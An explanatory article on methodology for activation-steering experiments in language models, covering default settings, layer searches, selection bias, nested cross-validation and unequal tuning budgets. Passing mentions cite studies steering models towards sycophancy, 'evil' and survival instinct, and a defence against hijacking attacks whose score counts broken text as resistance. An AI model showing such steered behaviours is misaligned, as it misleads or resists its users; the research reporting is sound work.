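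With the default of 2 or 16 heads, a researcher would have wrongly reported that function vectors don't work for capital cities in Mistral. A vector from 512 heads does make the model name capitals. But the original work on function vectors also claimed that a small number of heads carry the information about the task. The 512-head vector gives that claim little support, because adding up half of the model's heads is not very different from averaging the whole activation.

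The failure with few heads doesn't quite refute the claim either. The researchers add heads to the vector in order of their indirect effect. If that ranking puts the important heads too low in Mistral, a small set could still be enough for the task, but the vector would include the whole set only after they had added many irrelevant heads. To test this, they would have to remove heads from the working 128-head vector and see how few are enough.

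The same thing happens in milder form elsewhere. Vectors from relatively few heads worked best for most kinds of task, including translation into English, but translation out of English worked better with 64 or 128 heads than with 2, 16 or 32. Models trained further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions, did better than their base versions when the vector used many heads. A default of about ten heads would therefore have underestimated the vectors' effect more for some tasks and models than for others.

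### A method that tuning did not rescue

Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers), a method for making answers more factual. DoLa turns the activation at an earlier layer into probabilities for the next token, compares them with the final probabilities, and favours tokens whose probability has grown. The method is based on the idea that factual knowledge enters gradually as the text passes through the layers.

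The researcher has to choose which layers can serve as the earlier layer and set a cutoff that excludes unlikely tokens. Da Silva and colleagues tested nine different settings on ten models. They first tried four ranges of layers with the original paper's cutoff, then tried the best range with six cutoffs, one of which they had already tried.

One test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The share of questions on which the model preferred the true answer rose from 26% to 32% for the original Llama 7B, on which the DoLa paper had reported results, and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. The other eight models gained little or nothing, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. On FACTOR, a test of choosing the correct continuation of a news text, Llama 7B rose from 58% to 63%, Pythia fell from 51% to 48%, and the rest changed by at most about one point.

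With DoLa, Qwen 2 7B's accuracy on FACTOR varied from 50% to 68% depending on the range of layers. The model scores 69% without DoLa, so the method lowered accuracy even at the best setting tested.

Nine settings are a small sample of the possible sets of layers. The failure is more convincing because the researchers also looked for its cause. They followed the probabilities of right and wrong answers through the layers and found that both stay low, then rise sharply at the same layer. Comparing the final layer with an early one therefore gives little information about which answer is right, and changing the early layer wouldn't help much.

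### Steering as a search problem

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, treat steering with a single vector as a search over layer and strength with a limited number of trials. They ask whether concepts that seem hard to steer lack a usable direction, or whether researchers stopped searching too early.

They steered three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) towards 20 styles of answering, such as humorous, sycophantic, or obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. For each setting, the model answered 100 questions, and another model graded the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they expressed the concept and how coherent they were. The score to maximise was the average of the two:

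U(ℓ, α) = ½ × (concept score + coherence score)

An optimiser searched over every layer and nine strengths from 0.5 to 4.5, about 700 settings for the largest model. It used the scores so far to choose each new setting and stopped after 50 trials. Robertson and colleagues measured a concept's difficulty by the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score found in that run. The average was 13.7 trials with a standard deviation of 10.7, so some concepts needed few trials and others needed a large share of the 50.

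The best settings they found varied a good deal:

| Concept | Gemma 3 27B: layer, strength | Best score | Llama 3.3 70B: layer, strength | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 49, 2.0 | 92.9 | 5, 1.0 | 93.5 |
| Hedging | 33, 3.5 | 91.3 | 44, 2.5 | 90.3 |
| Humorous | 28, 2.0 | 86.6 | 29, 2.5 | 77.5 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 34, 4.75 | 81.9 | 34, 4.0 | 66.1 |
| Evil | 37, 2.5 | 79.8 | 30, 2.0 | 59.9 |

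Robertson and colleagues argue from results like these that two kinds of failure look the same in experiments with fixed settings. If a concept does badly at layer 30 with strength 2, a researcher who tests only that setting can't tell whether no single direction captures the concept or its direction works at layer 44.

The argument is right in principle, but the layers in the table may exaggerate how often a fixed layer fails. On Gemma 3 27B, the best layer for 16 of the 20 concepts was between 28 and 34, so one layer in that range might have worked reasonably well for most of them. On Llama 3.3 70B, the best layers were spread more widely, mostly between 24 and 45. The best layer also means little when a concept has a broad range of good settings. Llama's best layer for "professional" was 5, probably because the model already writes formally and almost any gentle push gets a high score.

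A fluent answer with no trace of the concept gets about 50, because coherence makes up half of the score. The best score the search found for "evil" on Llama, 59.9, is therefore only a little better than no steering.

### Predicting the layer before steering

A researcher can narrow the search by examining the activations used to compute the steering vector. Robertson and colleagues had 500 activation differences per concept, from five pairs of prompts and 100 questions. At each layer, they computed the average cosine similarity between all pairs of differences, using activations at the last token of the prompt. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so a high average means that the differences point in similar directions at that layer.

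They then limited the search to the 15 layers with the highest agreement. The average number of trials needed fell by about 40%, from 13.7 to 8.2, while the best score changed by only 0.16 points on average. At four or five minutes per trial, the guide saves roughly 25 minutes per concept.

The guide noticeably lowered the best score for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. For the Golden Gate Bridge on Gemma 2 2B, agreement peaked in early layers, but the unrestricted search got its best results at layers 24 and 25. These failures mostly occurred where agreement varied across the layers differently at the end of the prompt than during the answer. The researchers could check for this difference in advance, and adding the layers with the highest agreement during the answer cut the number of failures from eight to four.

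Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used a different predictor that Braun had introduced for comparing datasets. It measures how well the steering direction separates the two groups of training examples, those that match the target behaviour and those that don't. The researcher projects every activation onto the line through the two group averages and rescales the line so that the averages lie at −1 and +1. The discriminability index is then

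d′ = 2 / s

where s is the typical spread within a group (the square root of the average of the two variances). With s = 0.65, d′ is about 3.1 and the groups barely overlap. With s = 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

Braun had computed d′ at a single layer to predict which behaviours steer well. Hundia and colleagues computed it at 22 layers to choose where to steer, on five behaviours and three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. A full sweep, which tried five strengths at every layer, took 110 runs. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took 5 runs, and steering at each of the top three took 15. The table shows the median share of the full sweep's improvement that these shorter searches recovered.

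| Test and source of the steering vector | Top layer (5 runs) | Top three layers (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer token | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the answer | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

The medians hide some large gaps between the top three layers and the full sweep. With vectors from the last token of the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.60 for hallucination (on a scale from 0 to 1) with the top three layers and 0.97 after the full sweep. With vectors from the average over the answer, the same model scored 0.50 for survival instinct with the top three layers and 0.76 after the full sweep. The test sets were also small, with 50 questions for multiple choice and 32 for free text.

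Despite these misses, predictors like these allow a better default than using the same layer for every task. A researcher can fix the rule "steer where d′ is highest" in advance and use it to choose a layer for each task. The rule relies only on the activations used to build the vector, so it needs no validation or test data. It doesn't determine the steering strength, however, and Hundia and colleagues still tried five strengths at each layer they chose.

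### Concept granularity

Robertson and colleagues found that some concepts stayed hard to steer even with the guide. To explain this, they distinguished two reasons why activation differences can disagree. Two prompts may describe the concept differently, which better prompts could fix, or the direction may change with the question, so that "be funny" points one way in an answer about taxes and another in an answer about cats.

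They call their measure of the second problem concept granularity. Let γ be the average cosine similarity between differences from the same question but different prompts, and let A be the average over all pairs. Then

G = γ / A

Only about 1,000 of the 124,750 pairs share a question, so A depends almost entirely on agreement between prompts from different questions. If prompts agree at 0.6 within a question and the overall average is also 0.6, G is 1 and one direction suits all questions. If the overall average is 0.4, G is 1.5, and a steering vector averaged over the questions fits each of them less well.

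Concepts with higher granularity tended to need more trials (a correlation of 0.44) and reach lower best scores (−0.46). These correlations account for only about a fifth of the variation, so granularity is a rough warning sign. On Gemma 3 27B, "hallucinating" had the lowest granularity, 0.73, and a best score of 91.3. Constantly citing books and media had the highest granularity, 1.18, and still scored 87.6.

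The correlation with the best score limits the paper's argument, because it suggests that too little searching doesn't fully explain poor steering. After long searches, high-granularity concepts still had lower best scores, which stayed below what the researchers got by simply instructing the model in the prompt. The directions also varied in ways that a single vector can't match at any strength. On average across the three models, 42% of this variation came from the question, only 16% came from the wording of the prompts, and the rest depended on the combination of the two.

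### Behaviours that stay unreliable

Researchers had noticed that steering worked unevenly before anyone studied the search itself. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. For every question, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit difference between the answer that matched the target behaviour and the one that didn't. They fitted a straight line to the logit difference against steering strength and called its slope steerability. A negative slope means steering pushes the model away from the target behaviour.

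On several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes, so a different strength would probably not have helped. If steering at strength α changes the logit difference on question i by about sᵢα, questions with a negative slope sᵢ move the wrong way at every positive α. Reversing the vector only swaps which questions move the right way. This holds as long as the response is close to linear, which is more plausible at moderate strengths than near the strength where the text becomes incoherent.

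A different layer might have improved steering on the datasets where it worked poorly. Tan and colleagues swept all layers on validation data and found that the best one was much the same for many datasets, so they used layer 13 for every dataset in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen. These shared, tuned settings could still have been wrong for some behaviours. But the datasets where steering worked poorly in Llama tended to be the same ones in Qwen. That overlap is more likely if those behaviours are hard to steer in general than if the chosen layer happened to be wrong for them in both models.

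They also found that the vectors had picked up features of the test format. Steering worked better on some datasets when the target answer was labelled A, and on others when it was labelled B, even though the training examples were balanced. The answer labels therefore accounted for part of how steerable a behaviour appeared.

Braun attributes unreliable steering to the model representing the behaviour in a way that a straight direction fits poorly. Datasets were less steerable when their matching and non-matching examples overlapped along the steering direction. Seven ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and the same datasets tended to do badly with all of them. However, Braun used a single default setting, with the layer taken from Tan and colleagues. The results support Braun's explanation for failures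 at that setting, but don't show that steering would still fail after tuning for each behaviour.

The sweeps by Hundia and colleagues suggest that some behaviours that seem hard to steer can be steered well with tuned settings. Tan and colleagues list the preference for small immediate rewards as a weakly steerable behaviour with two clusters of responses. With a layer and strength chosen for that behaviour, Hundia and colleagues raised the share of matching answers from 24% to 98% on Gemma 2 9B and from 34% to 92% on Qwen 3.5 9B. They used newer models, strengths up to 10 and a different measure of success, so their results don't directly refute the earlier finding, but they do show that a behaviour that is hard to steer in one experiment can be among the most steerable in another.

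### What a null result is worth

The numbers from Da Silva and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Their full search found a vector that recovered half of five-shot accuracy for 76% of model-task pairs, and the defaults found one for only 47%. The defaults therefore missed 29 of every 76 effects, or about 38%. Let p be the probability, before the experiment, that some setting works, and let m be the probability that the default misses a real effect. If the test gives no false positives, then after a null result

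P(some setting works | null) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If the effect has a 50% prior probability (p) and the default settings miss 38% of real effects (m), the probability that the effect is real after a null result is about 28%. The null result is evidence against the effect, but it remains quite possible. If the researcher is looking for a vector that recovers 90% of five-shot accuracy, the defaults missed 32 of 52 such vectors, and the probability falls only from 50% to 38%. To lower it to 5%, the experiment would have to miss no more than about one real effect in 20.

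These values of m are specific to function vectors and could be too high or too low. Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer even for their defaults, so an experiment with one fixed layer would probably miss more effects. But some of the effects that only the full search found may have been due to chance.

Trying more settings strengthens a null result by an amount the researcher can calculate. If a fraction f of all settings would show the effect, then n settings chosen at random all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. When 5% of settings work, a single try misses the effect 95% of the time, 14 tries all miss it about half the time, and 59 tries all miss it less than 5% of the time. If 59 random settings all fail, the researcher can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of settings work, provided the test at each setting was sensitive enough to detect the effect. The effect could still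 exist in a very narrow range of settings that were not tried.

The researcher can also learn something from what else happened at the failed setting:

| Observation at the failed setting | What the null result is worth |
|---|---|
| The output probabilities barely change | Very little, because the push was probably too weak |
| The model's text breaks down | Very little, because the push was too strong |
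| Vectors for other tasks fail as well | Little, because the setting or the code may be at fault |
| The text stays fluent and the output changes, but not towards antonyms | More, because the vector had an influence and it was the wrong one |

A search over layers and strengths tests only one vector, so it can miss an effect that another vector would show. Hundia and colleagues ran their full sweep on Qwen 3.5 9B with a survival-instinct vector averaged over the answer, and after 110 runs the score had risen only from 0.39 to 0.45. A vector from the last token of the prompt raised the score from 0.41 to 0.99, so the behaviour could be steered in that model, even though the first result had looked like good evidence that it couldn't.

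If the antonym vector fails at every layer and relative strength tested, the researcher can claim that this vector, built from these prompts, doesn't produce antonyms at those settings. To claim that the model has no usable direction for opposites, they would need failures from several ways of building the vector, and preferably a reason for those failures, such as the one Da Silva and colleagues found for DoLa.

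## How tuning on each task inflates the result

A wide search can find an effect that a default setting misses, but it also makes a high score more likely to occur by chance. Suppose a researcher tries the antonym vector at eight strengths in each of 28 layers, scores all 224 settings on the same 50 words, and reports the best one. Even if every setting has a true accuracy of 50%, the best score will be about 70% on average.

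### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose all k settings have the same true score S. The score the researcher observes for setting i is then

Xᵢ = S + εᵢ

where the errors εᵢ are roughly normal, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The researcher reports the largest Xᵢ, so the average selection bias is E[max εᵢ]. Although each error averages zero, the largest of many errors is usually positive.

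A short argument limits how large this bias can be. For any positive number δ, Jensen's inequality gives exp(δ E[max εᵢ]) ≤ E[exp(δ max εᵢ)]. The largest of k positive numbers is at most their sum, and for a normal error exp(δεᵢ) averages exp(δ²σ²/2). So

exp(δ E[max εᵢ]) ≤ k exp(δ²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by δ gives E[max εᵢ] ≤ (ln k)/δ + δσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at δ = √(2 ln k)/σ, where it becomes

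E[max εᵢ] ≤ σ√(2 ln k)

*On the Role of Channel Capacity in Learning Gaussian Mixture Models* (2022) calls this result classical and notes that the bound is nearly exact when the errors are uncorrelated and k is large.

With 50 words and a true accuracy of 50%, σ is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7.1 percentage points. For 224 settings, √(2 ln k) is about 3.3, so the bias is at most 23 points. If the errors are independent and normal, the bias is about 2.8σ, or 20 points. With 500 words, σ falls to 2.2 points and the bias to about 6.

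The table shows the average accuracy of the winning setting when every setting's true accuracy is 50%.

| Settings tried | 50 test words | 500 test words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 61% | 53% |
| 224 | 70% | 56% |
| 2,048 | 74% | 58% |

If the researcher has 50 words for antonyms and 500 for plurals, the tuned scores will be around 70% and 56%. The true effects are identical and only the sizes of the test sets differ, but a reader might conclude that antonyms are easier to steer.

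The bias remains after averaging over tasks, because the best setting's score on each task tends to be too high. With 20 tasks of 50 words each, tuning on each task still gives an average of about 70%. If the researcher instead chooses one setting for all tasks by its average over all 1,000 words, the chosen setting scores about 54%, because errors on different tasks partly cancel before the researcher picks a setting.

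Searching over settings inflates the score most when their true scores are nearly equal. If one setting is far better than the rest, the researcher will pick it regardless of the error in its measured score, so that error will average about zero.

### Settings that succeed and fail together

The 20-point figure also assumes that errors at different settings are independent. But steering at layer 12 and at layer 13 will often succeed on the same words, so if the test set happens to contain many easy words, both scores rise together.

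A standard way to describe this, which *The graph alignment problem* (2024) uses in a proof, splits each error into a shared part and a separate part. If every pair of settings has correlation ρ, then

εᵢ = σ(√ρ z₀ + √(1−ρ) zᵢ)

where z₀ and all the zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The shared part z₀ raises or lowers every score equally, so it has no influence on which setting wins, and it averages zero. Only the separate parts produce selection bias, which shrinks by a factor of √(1−ρ). With ρ = 0.75, the expected winning score on 50 words falls from 70% to 60%, and with ρ = 0.9 it falls to 56%.

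Real settings are correlated to different degrees, since neighbouring layers resemble each other more than distant ones do. The bound σ√(2 ln k) still holds because, as *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) points out, its proof doesn't require independence. But the actual bias could be anywhere from almost zero to the bound, so a researcher can't correct a tuned score by subtracting a standard amount. Measuring the chosen setting on new data is safer.

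### Separating selection from measurement

The simplest remedy is to split the words into training, validation and test sets. If all 224 settings have a true accuracy of 50% and the researcher picks the one that scores highest on 50 validation words, it will score about 70% on those words but, on average, 50% on the test words.

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes in a real steering experiment. They compared vectors from the last token of a prompt that asks for a behaviour, such as mentioning cats or answering angrily, with vectors averaged over an answer that shows it. In the main experiment, they searched for the best combination of layer used to build the vector, layer to steer and strength, and reported its score on the same questions they had used for the search. They later repeated the comparison with five random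 splits, choosing the settings on one set of questions and measuring them on another. The table shows how many points higher the success rate was with the prompt-based vectors.

| Model | Same questions for selection and scoring | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.5 | 28.1 |

The advantage shrank by less than a tenth, so selection bias explains little of the advantage. The individual success rates may have been more inflated than the advantage was, because errors that raise both rates partly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Splitting the questions also left fewer for choosing settings, which may account for some of the drop.

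Even when the data is split, test questions can leak into tuning. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered models to agree less often with a user's stated opinion. To avoid inflating the results by tuning on test questions, they tuned the steering strength on half of their 300 questions and kept both answer orders of a question in the same half. They did this for five random splits, took the strength chosen most often, and tested it on three random halves. They note in a footnote that 18 to 22 of the 150 questions in each test half had probably also been in a tuning half from another split. The effect is probably small because there were only eight candidate strengths and few repeated questions, but they did not measure it.

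### Cross-validation and nested cross-validation

A researcher with only 100 words may not want to set half of them aside for testing, and can use cross-validation instead. In the five-fold version, the researcher divides the words into five groups of 20, builds the vector from four groups, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been the test group. The average of the five scores uses all 100 words, and no vector is scored on a word used to build it.

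This average is a fair estimate if the researcher fixed the setting beforehand. If they compute it for 224 settings and report the best, the same selection bias returns.

Nested cross-validation puts the search inside the procedure:

1. Set aside 20 of the 100 words.
2. Split the other 80 into five groups of 16. For each group, build the vector from the remaining 64 words and score all 224 settings on the 16.
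3. Choose the setting with the best average over the five groups.
4. Rebuild the vector from all 80 words and measure it at the chosen setting on the 20 words set aside.
5. Repeat these steps with each of the other four groups of 20, then average the five results.

This takes about 5,600 scoring runs instead of 224, although each run uses few words. If the five rounds choose different settings, the final average doesn't describe any one setting.

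Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tested a classifier with two hyperparameters on 13 standard datasets, with and without nested cross-validation. Without nesting, they chose the hyperparameters once on all the data and then ran cross-validation with them fixed. With nesting, they chose the hyperparameters again inside each fold. The error rate was lower without nesting on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. On 11 of them, the difference was more than twice its standard error.

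These biases are much smaller than the 20 points in the antonym example, partly because most of the datasets had hundreds of examples or more, and tuning only two hyperparameters limits how much a score can rise by chance. Still, Cawley and Talbot found that in many cases the bias was about as large as the typical difference between competing learning algorithms.

### When the search picks a worse setting

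Picking the highest-scoring setting can inflate the reported score without leading to a worse choice. If all 224 settings have a true accuracy of 50%, the top setting's measured 70% is too high, but no other setting would have been better. In other cases, a bad setting outscores a good one by chance, and the researcher ends up with a worse intervention.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, distinguish meta-overfitting from overtuning. Meta-overfitting is the gap between the selected setting's validation and test scores. Overtuning occurs when the search finds a setting with better true performance, then drops it for one that only looks better on the validation data. They reanalysed tuning runs from seven collections of machine-learning experiments. Among runs where the search had at some point improved on its starting setting by more than a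 negligible amount, about 60% lost none of the improvement, but about 10% ended with a setting worse than the one they started from.

More hyperparameters can make this worse. Cawley and Talbot compared their classifier with a more flexible version with a separate scale for each input feature. The flexible version can reproduce the simpler one exactly, so its best setting is at least as good. But after tuning, it did significantly better on only one of the 13 datasets and significantly worse on most of the others. On a heart disease dataset, its error rate was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simpler version.

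With very few validation examples, a search may hardly help. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) examined claims that language models can learn a task from a handful of examples. Earlier researchers had given the model only a few examples but used many more to choose the prompt's wording and other settings. Perez and colleagues instead chose among up to 16 prompts per task using only the five examples that the model also saw. They tested nine models on 41 types of factual question, such as where a person was born.

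Prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt on average, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. The researchers identified the best prompt by its accuracy on held-out questions, so selection bias may have inflated its score and therefore the gap, but this doesn't affect the chosen prompts' own scores.

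Perez and colleagues argue that validation examples count as data the method has used. A researcher who builds a function vector from ten antonym pairs and uses another 500 to choose the layer has used 510 pairs, and should compare the result with other methods that use 510.

### How inference-time intervention chose its settings

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), an influential steering paper, carefully controls most of these problems but leaves some open. The researchers tried to make models answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. For every attention head in the original Llama 7B, they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. They then steered the K heads with the most accurate probes, shifting each head's output along a truthful direction by α times its typical spread in that direction.

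They chose the number of heads, K, and the strength, α, using 5% of the questions to train the probes and another 5% for validation, 81 questions in all. After looking at several scores, they settled on K = 48 and α = 15.

The researchers chose the heads and directions using two-fold cross-validation. They divided the questions into halves and split one half 4:1 into a training set for the probes and a validation set for ranking the heads. They computed the directions from that whole half and tested the intervention on the other half, then swapped the halves and combined the answers. They never tested heads or directions on questions they had used to choose them.

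The main score was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. It rose from 30.5% to 42.3% for Llama 7B and from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions.

One of the procedure's three possible leaks is that the questions used to tune K and α appear to be in the final test too, because the two halves cover all of TruthfulQA. This overlap can't explain much of the gain. Even if tuning had raised the score on the 41 or so validation questions by 20 points, the score over all 817 questions would have risen by only about one point.

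The researchers also chose the type of direction by its test results. The difference between the average activations for true and false answers scored 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe's own direction and 33.4% for a direction from an unsupervised method. They then used the highest-scoring type in most other experiments. Picking the best of three equally good directions on 817 questions would add about 1.5 points at most, so luck is unlikely to explain the 7.5-point lead.

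A control in the same experiment supports this. Li and colleagues searched for the best strength separately for each type of direction, including a random one. At its best strength, the random direction scored 31.2%, only 0.7 points above the unsteered model, so the search alone produced almost none of the gain.

It is harder to rule out that the method learned something specific to TruthfulQA. Some of its questions are very similar, such as one that compares winters in London and New York and another that compares winters in Paris and New York. A random split will put many such pairs in different halves. A large share of the questions also have an answer that rejects the premise, such as that no food is popular with everyone in a country. A direction that makes the model reject premises would do well on both halves without making the model more truthful in general. Keeping related questions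 in the same half would fix the first problem but not the second, which affects the whole benchmark.

Li and colleagues tested this by applying the same directions and settings to three other question sets. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU's exam questions. The intervention raised multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA itself by 3.1 points, so on this measure the method worked about as well outside the benchmark as on it. The 12-point gain on TruthfulQA was in written answers, and the experiment does not show whether that gain would carry over too.

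### When the score rewards broken text

Held-out data protect against luck, but not against a score that measures the wrong thing. A model can get a perfect truthfulness score on TruthfulQA by answering "I have no comment" every time, so Li and colleagues multiplied truthfulness by informativeness. Selecting individual activation entries instead of whole heads raised the share of truthful answers from 45.1% to 55.3%, but lowered the combined score from 42.3% to 39.2%. Someone tuning for truthfulness alone would have picked the version that gave less useful answers.

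*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a clearer case. Its method is meant to make models follow the developer's instructions when a user's message conflicts with them. It amplifies what certain attention heads read from the developer's instruction and weakens what they read from the user's. The two strengths are hyperparameters, and the researchers tried 24 combinations on Llama 3.1 8B.

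One of their tests measured how well the model resists attempts to hijack it. At very high strengths, the text became so degraded that hijacking attempts failed for that reason alone. If a test counts every failed attack as a success for the defence, then

failed attacks = attacks the model resists + attacks that fail because the text is broken

A researcher who chose the setting with the most failed attacks could end up with a model that can't write a coherent sentence.

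Testing on new attacks wouldn't reveal the problem, because those attacks would fail for the same reason. The held-out score would be an accurate estimate of how often attacks fail, and adding more test examples would make it more precise, but it would still be a poor measure of how often the model follows the developer.

Kelkar and colleagues had this problem even though they tuned on a separate half of the questions. They chose each strength by how far it moved the model's preference compared with random vectors, and didn't check the quality of the text at that stage. For a vector based on a pacifist role, this led them to choose the highest strength for Qwen 3 32B, which made the model fall into repetitive loops. They noticed this and left the result out of their main figure.

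The remedy is to measure what the main score ignores. Zeng and colleagues used several such checks:

- They counted collapsed outputs, in which the most frequent five-token sequence appears more than twice. Steering every head gave slightly higher accuracy than steering selected heads, but collapse became 14 times as common. It was still rare, at 0.29% of outputs compared with 0.02%.
- They looked at each category of task separately, because the average over categories hid the false gains in hijacking defence.
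- They tested general ability. A simpler version of the method, which weakens the user's whole message, lowered accuracy on MMLU from 66.1% to 57.6%. Reducing how much it weakened the message brought MMLU back to 64.2%, and the model still followed the developer's instruction in 60.6% of conflicts, compared with 6.8% without steering.
- They steered the model when the two instructions agreed, where the intervention should change nothing. The average score fell by only 2 points, but two safety categories fell by 7.5 and 8.6 points.

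These checks work best if the researcher uses them during selection. For example, the researcher could accept only settings at which fewer than 1% of outputs collapse and MMLU drops by no more than 2 points, then pick the one with the highest score. The limits are a judgement, so the researcher should set them before seeing the results.

Researchers can also build the check into the score. Ye and colleagues counted an output as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and stayed readable, so "cat cat cat" did not count when the target behaviour was mentioning cats. Another language model graded the outputs and agreed with independent labels on 87% of a sample. A large search could still favour settings that score well because of the grader's mistakes. To check for this, Ye and colleagues regraded the outputs with a different model, which was more lenient but ranked the main vector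 sources in broadly the same order. Regrading is most useful when the second grader was not used to choose the settings.

### What a held-out tuned score describes

Researchers who tune on each task can still get unbiased results if they choose every setting on separate data, with a clean split and a sound metric. Those results apply to the whole procedure, including the search for settings.

Let θ̂(D) be the setting that the search chooses from a selection set D. A single split with fresh test words estimates S(θ̂(D)), the true score of the one setting the researcher found. Nested cross-validation estimates the average of this score over many possible selection sets:

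E_D[S(θ̂(D))]

This average is the performance to expect on new examples if someone collects a new selection set of the same size from the same task and runs the same search. It depends on the model, the method of building the vector, the candidate settings, the size of the selection set and the metric. It also assumes that future examples come from the same source as the researcher's.

For this reason, Cawley and Talbot recommend comparing combinations of a learning algorithm and a selection procedure instead of algorithms alone. They also found that a test can be misleading even when no test data leaks into tuning. A common shortcut was to tune a classifier on five training sets, take the median of the five settings, and use it on every training set. On artificial data, where they could keep all the training and test sets separate, this still gave lower error rates than tuning on each training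 set individually. The median setting draws on five times as much data, so its score overstates what a user with one training set would get.

*AmbiSteer* (2026) steers models that take images and text so that they respond to an ambiguous question by asking for clarification or listing its possible meanings. It chooses the layers by an average over models and datasets, partly to limit tuning for each condition. But it uses development data to tune the steering strength separately for each combination of model, dataset, vector type, number of steered layers and response type. Each test score therefore shows how well steering works when development data is available for that same combination.

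The antonym researcher's 41%, measured on new words after a search, has the same limits. It doesn't estimate how well the vector works at layer 9 with strength 1, or what someone with only ten validation words should expect. If a task has no labelled examples, the researcher can't run the search and would have to use a default setting or one chosen on other tasks.

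## Comparing methods that were tuned unequally

A method's tuned score depends on the search used to tune it, so comparing two tuned methods also means comparing their searches. Even when both methods get the same search budget, which one scores higher may depend on the size of that budget.

### Best score against budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed plotting the best score a researcher can expect after trying n settings. The researcher draws B settings at random, scores each on validation data, and sorts the scores from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_B. The expected best score after n random tries is then about

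E[best of n] = Σᵢ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ]

The first term in the brackets is the probability that all n tries score at most vᵢ, and the second is the probability that they all score below vᵢ. The difference is the probability that vᵢ is the best score found.

Suppose the researcher steers the model towards antonyms in two ways, with the vector v and with an SAE feature that responds to opposites. Five random settings give 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44% correct answers with v, and 0, 10, 20, 30 and 60% with the feature. The formula gives these expected best scores:

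| Settings tried | Vector v | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 24% |
| 2 | 42% | 35% |
| 3 | 42% | 42% |
| 4 | 43% | 46% |
| 10 | 44% | 57% |

The two methods are almost level with three tries each, and the feature is ahead from four onwards. When v gets ten tries and the feature gets one, v leads by 44 to 24, but the feature leads by 57 to 40 when the budgets are reversed. All these results come from the same ten measurements.

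Dodge and colleagues found a real case of this in a sentiment classification task. Logistic regression, the simpler method, had a higher expected score than a convolutional neural network when the tuning budget was at most about ten settings. With larger budgets, the network had the higher expected score.

The formula allows the same setting to be drawn twice, so its estimates are too low when n is close to B. For five tries with the SAE feature, it gives 49%, although trying all five settings would find the one that scores 60%. If the tries are all different, the bracket becomes C(i−1, n−1) / C(B, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With this change, the feature overtakes v at three tries instead of four. The curve also shows validation scores, so selection bias raises it.

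### Equal numbers of settings, unequal searches

Giving each method the same number of tries doesn't make the comparison fair, because the researcher also chooses the range of settings. If one in five settings works well for the SAE feature, ten random tries find a good one 89% of the time. If the researcher widens the range of strengths until only one in 20 works, ten tries find a good one only 40% of the time, so the same method has a much lower curve.

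A shared list of steering strengths can favour one method in the same way. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains steering vectors that act only on the prompt and compares them with another kind. The prompt-only vectors had lengths between 10 and 40, and their best strengths varied a good deal between concepts. The other vectors were mostly shorter than 10 and needed similar strengths for most concepts, so a short list of closely spaced strengths would suit them better.

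Some settings also take more time and computation to test than others. Testing another strength for an existing vector takes a few minutes of text generation, while testing another learning rate means training again. Some of the work happens before anyone counts settings, such as when a researcher picks one SAE feature out of thousands or uses a stronger model to write the prompt. A tuning budget should therefore include labelled examples, computation and outside help as well as the number of settings.

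The scores must also come from the same kind of test. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* distinguishes fair scores from oracle scores. A fair score uses half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the result, while an oracle score uses the test instructions for both. Comparing one method's oracle score with another's fair score favors the first method, even if both searches covered the same strengths.

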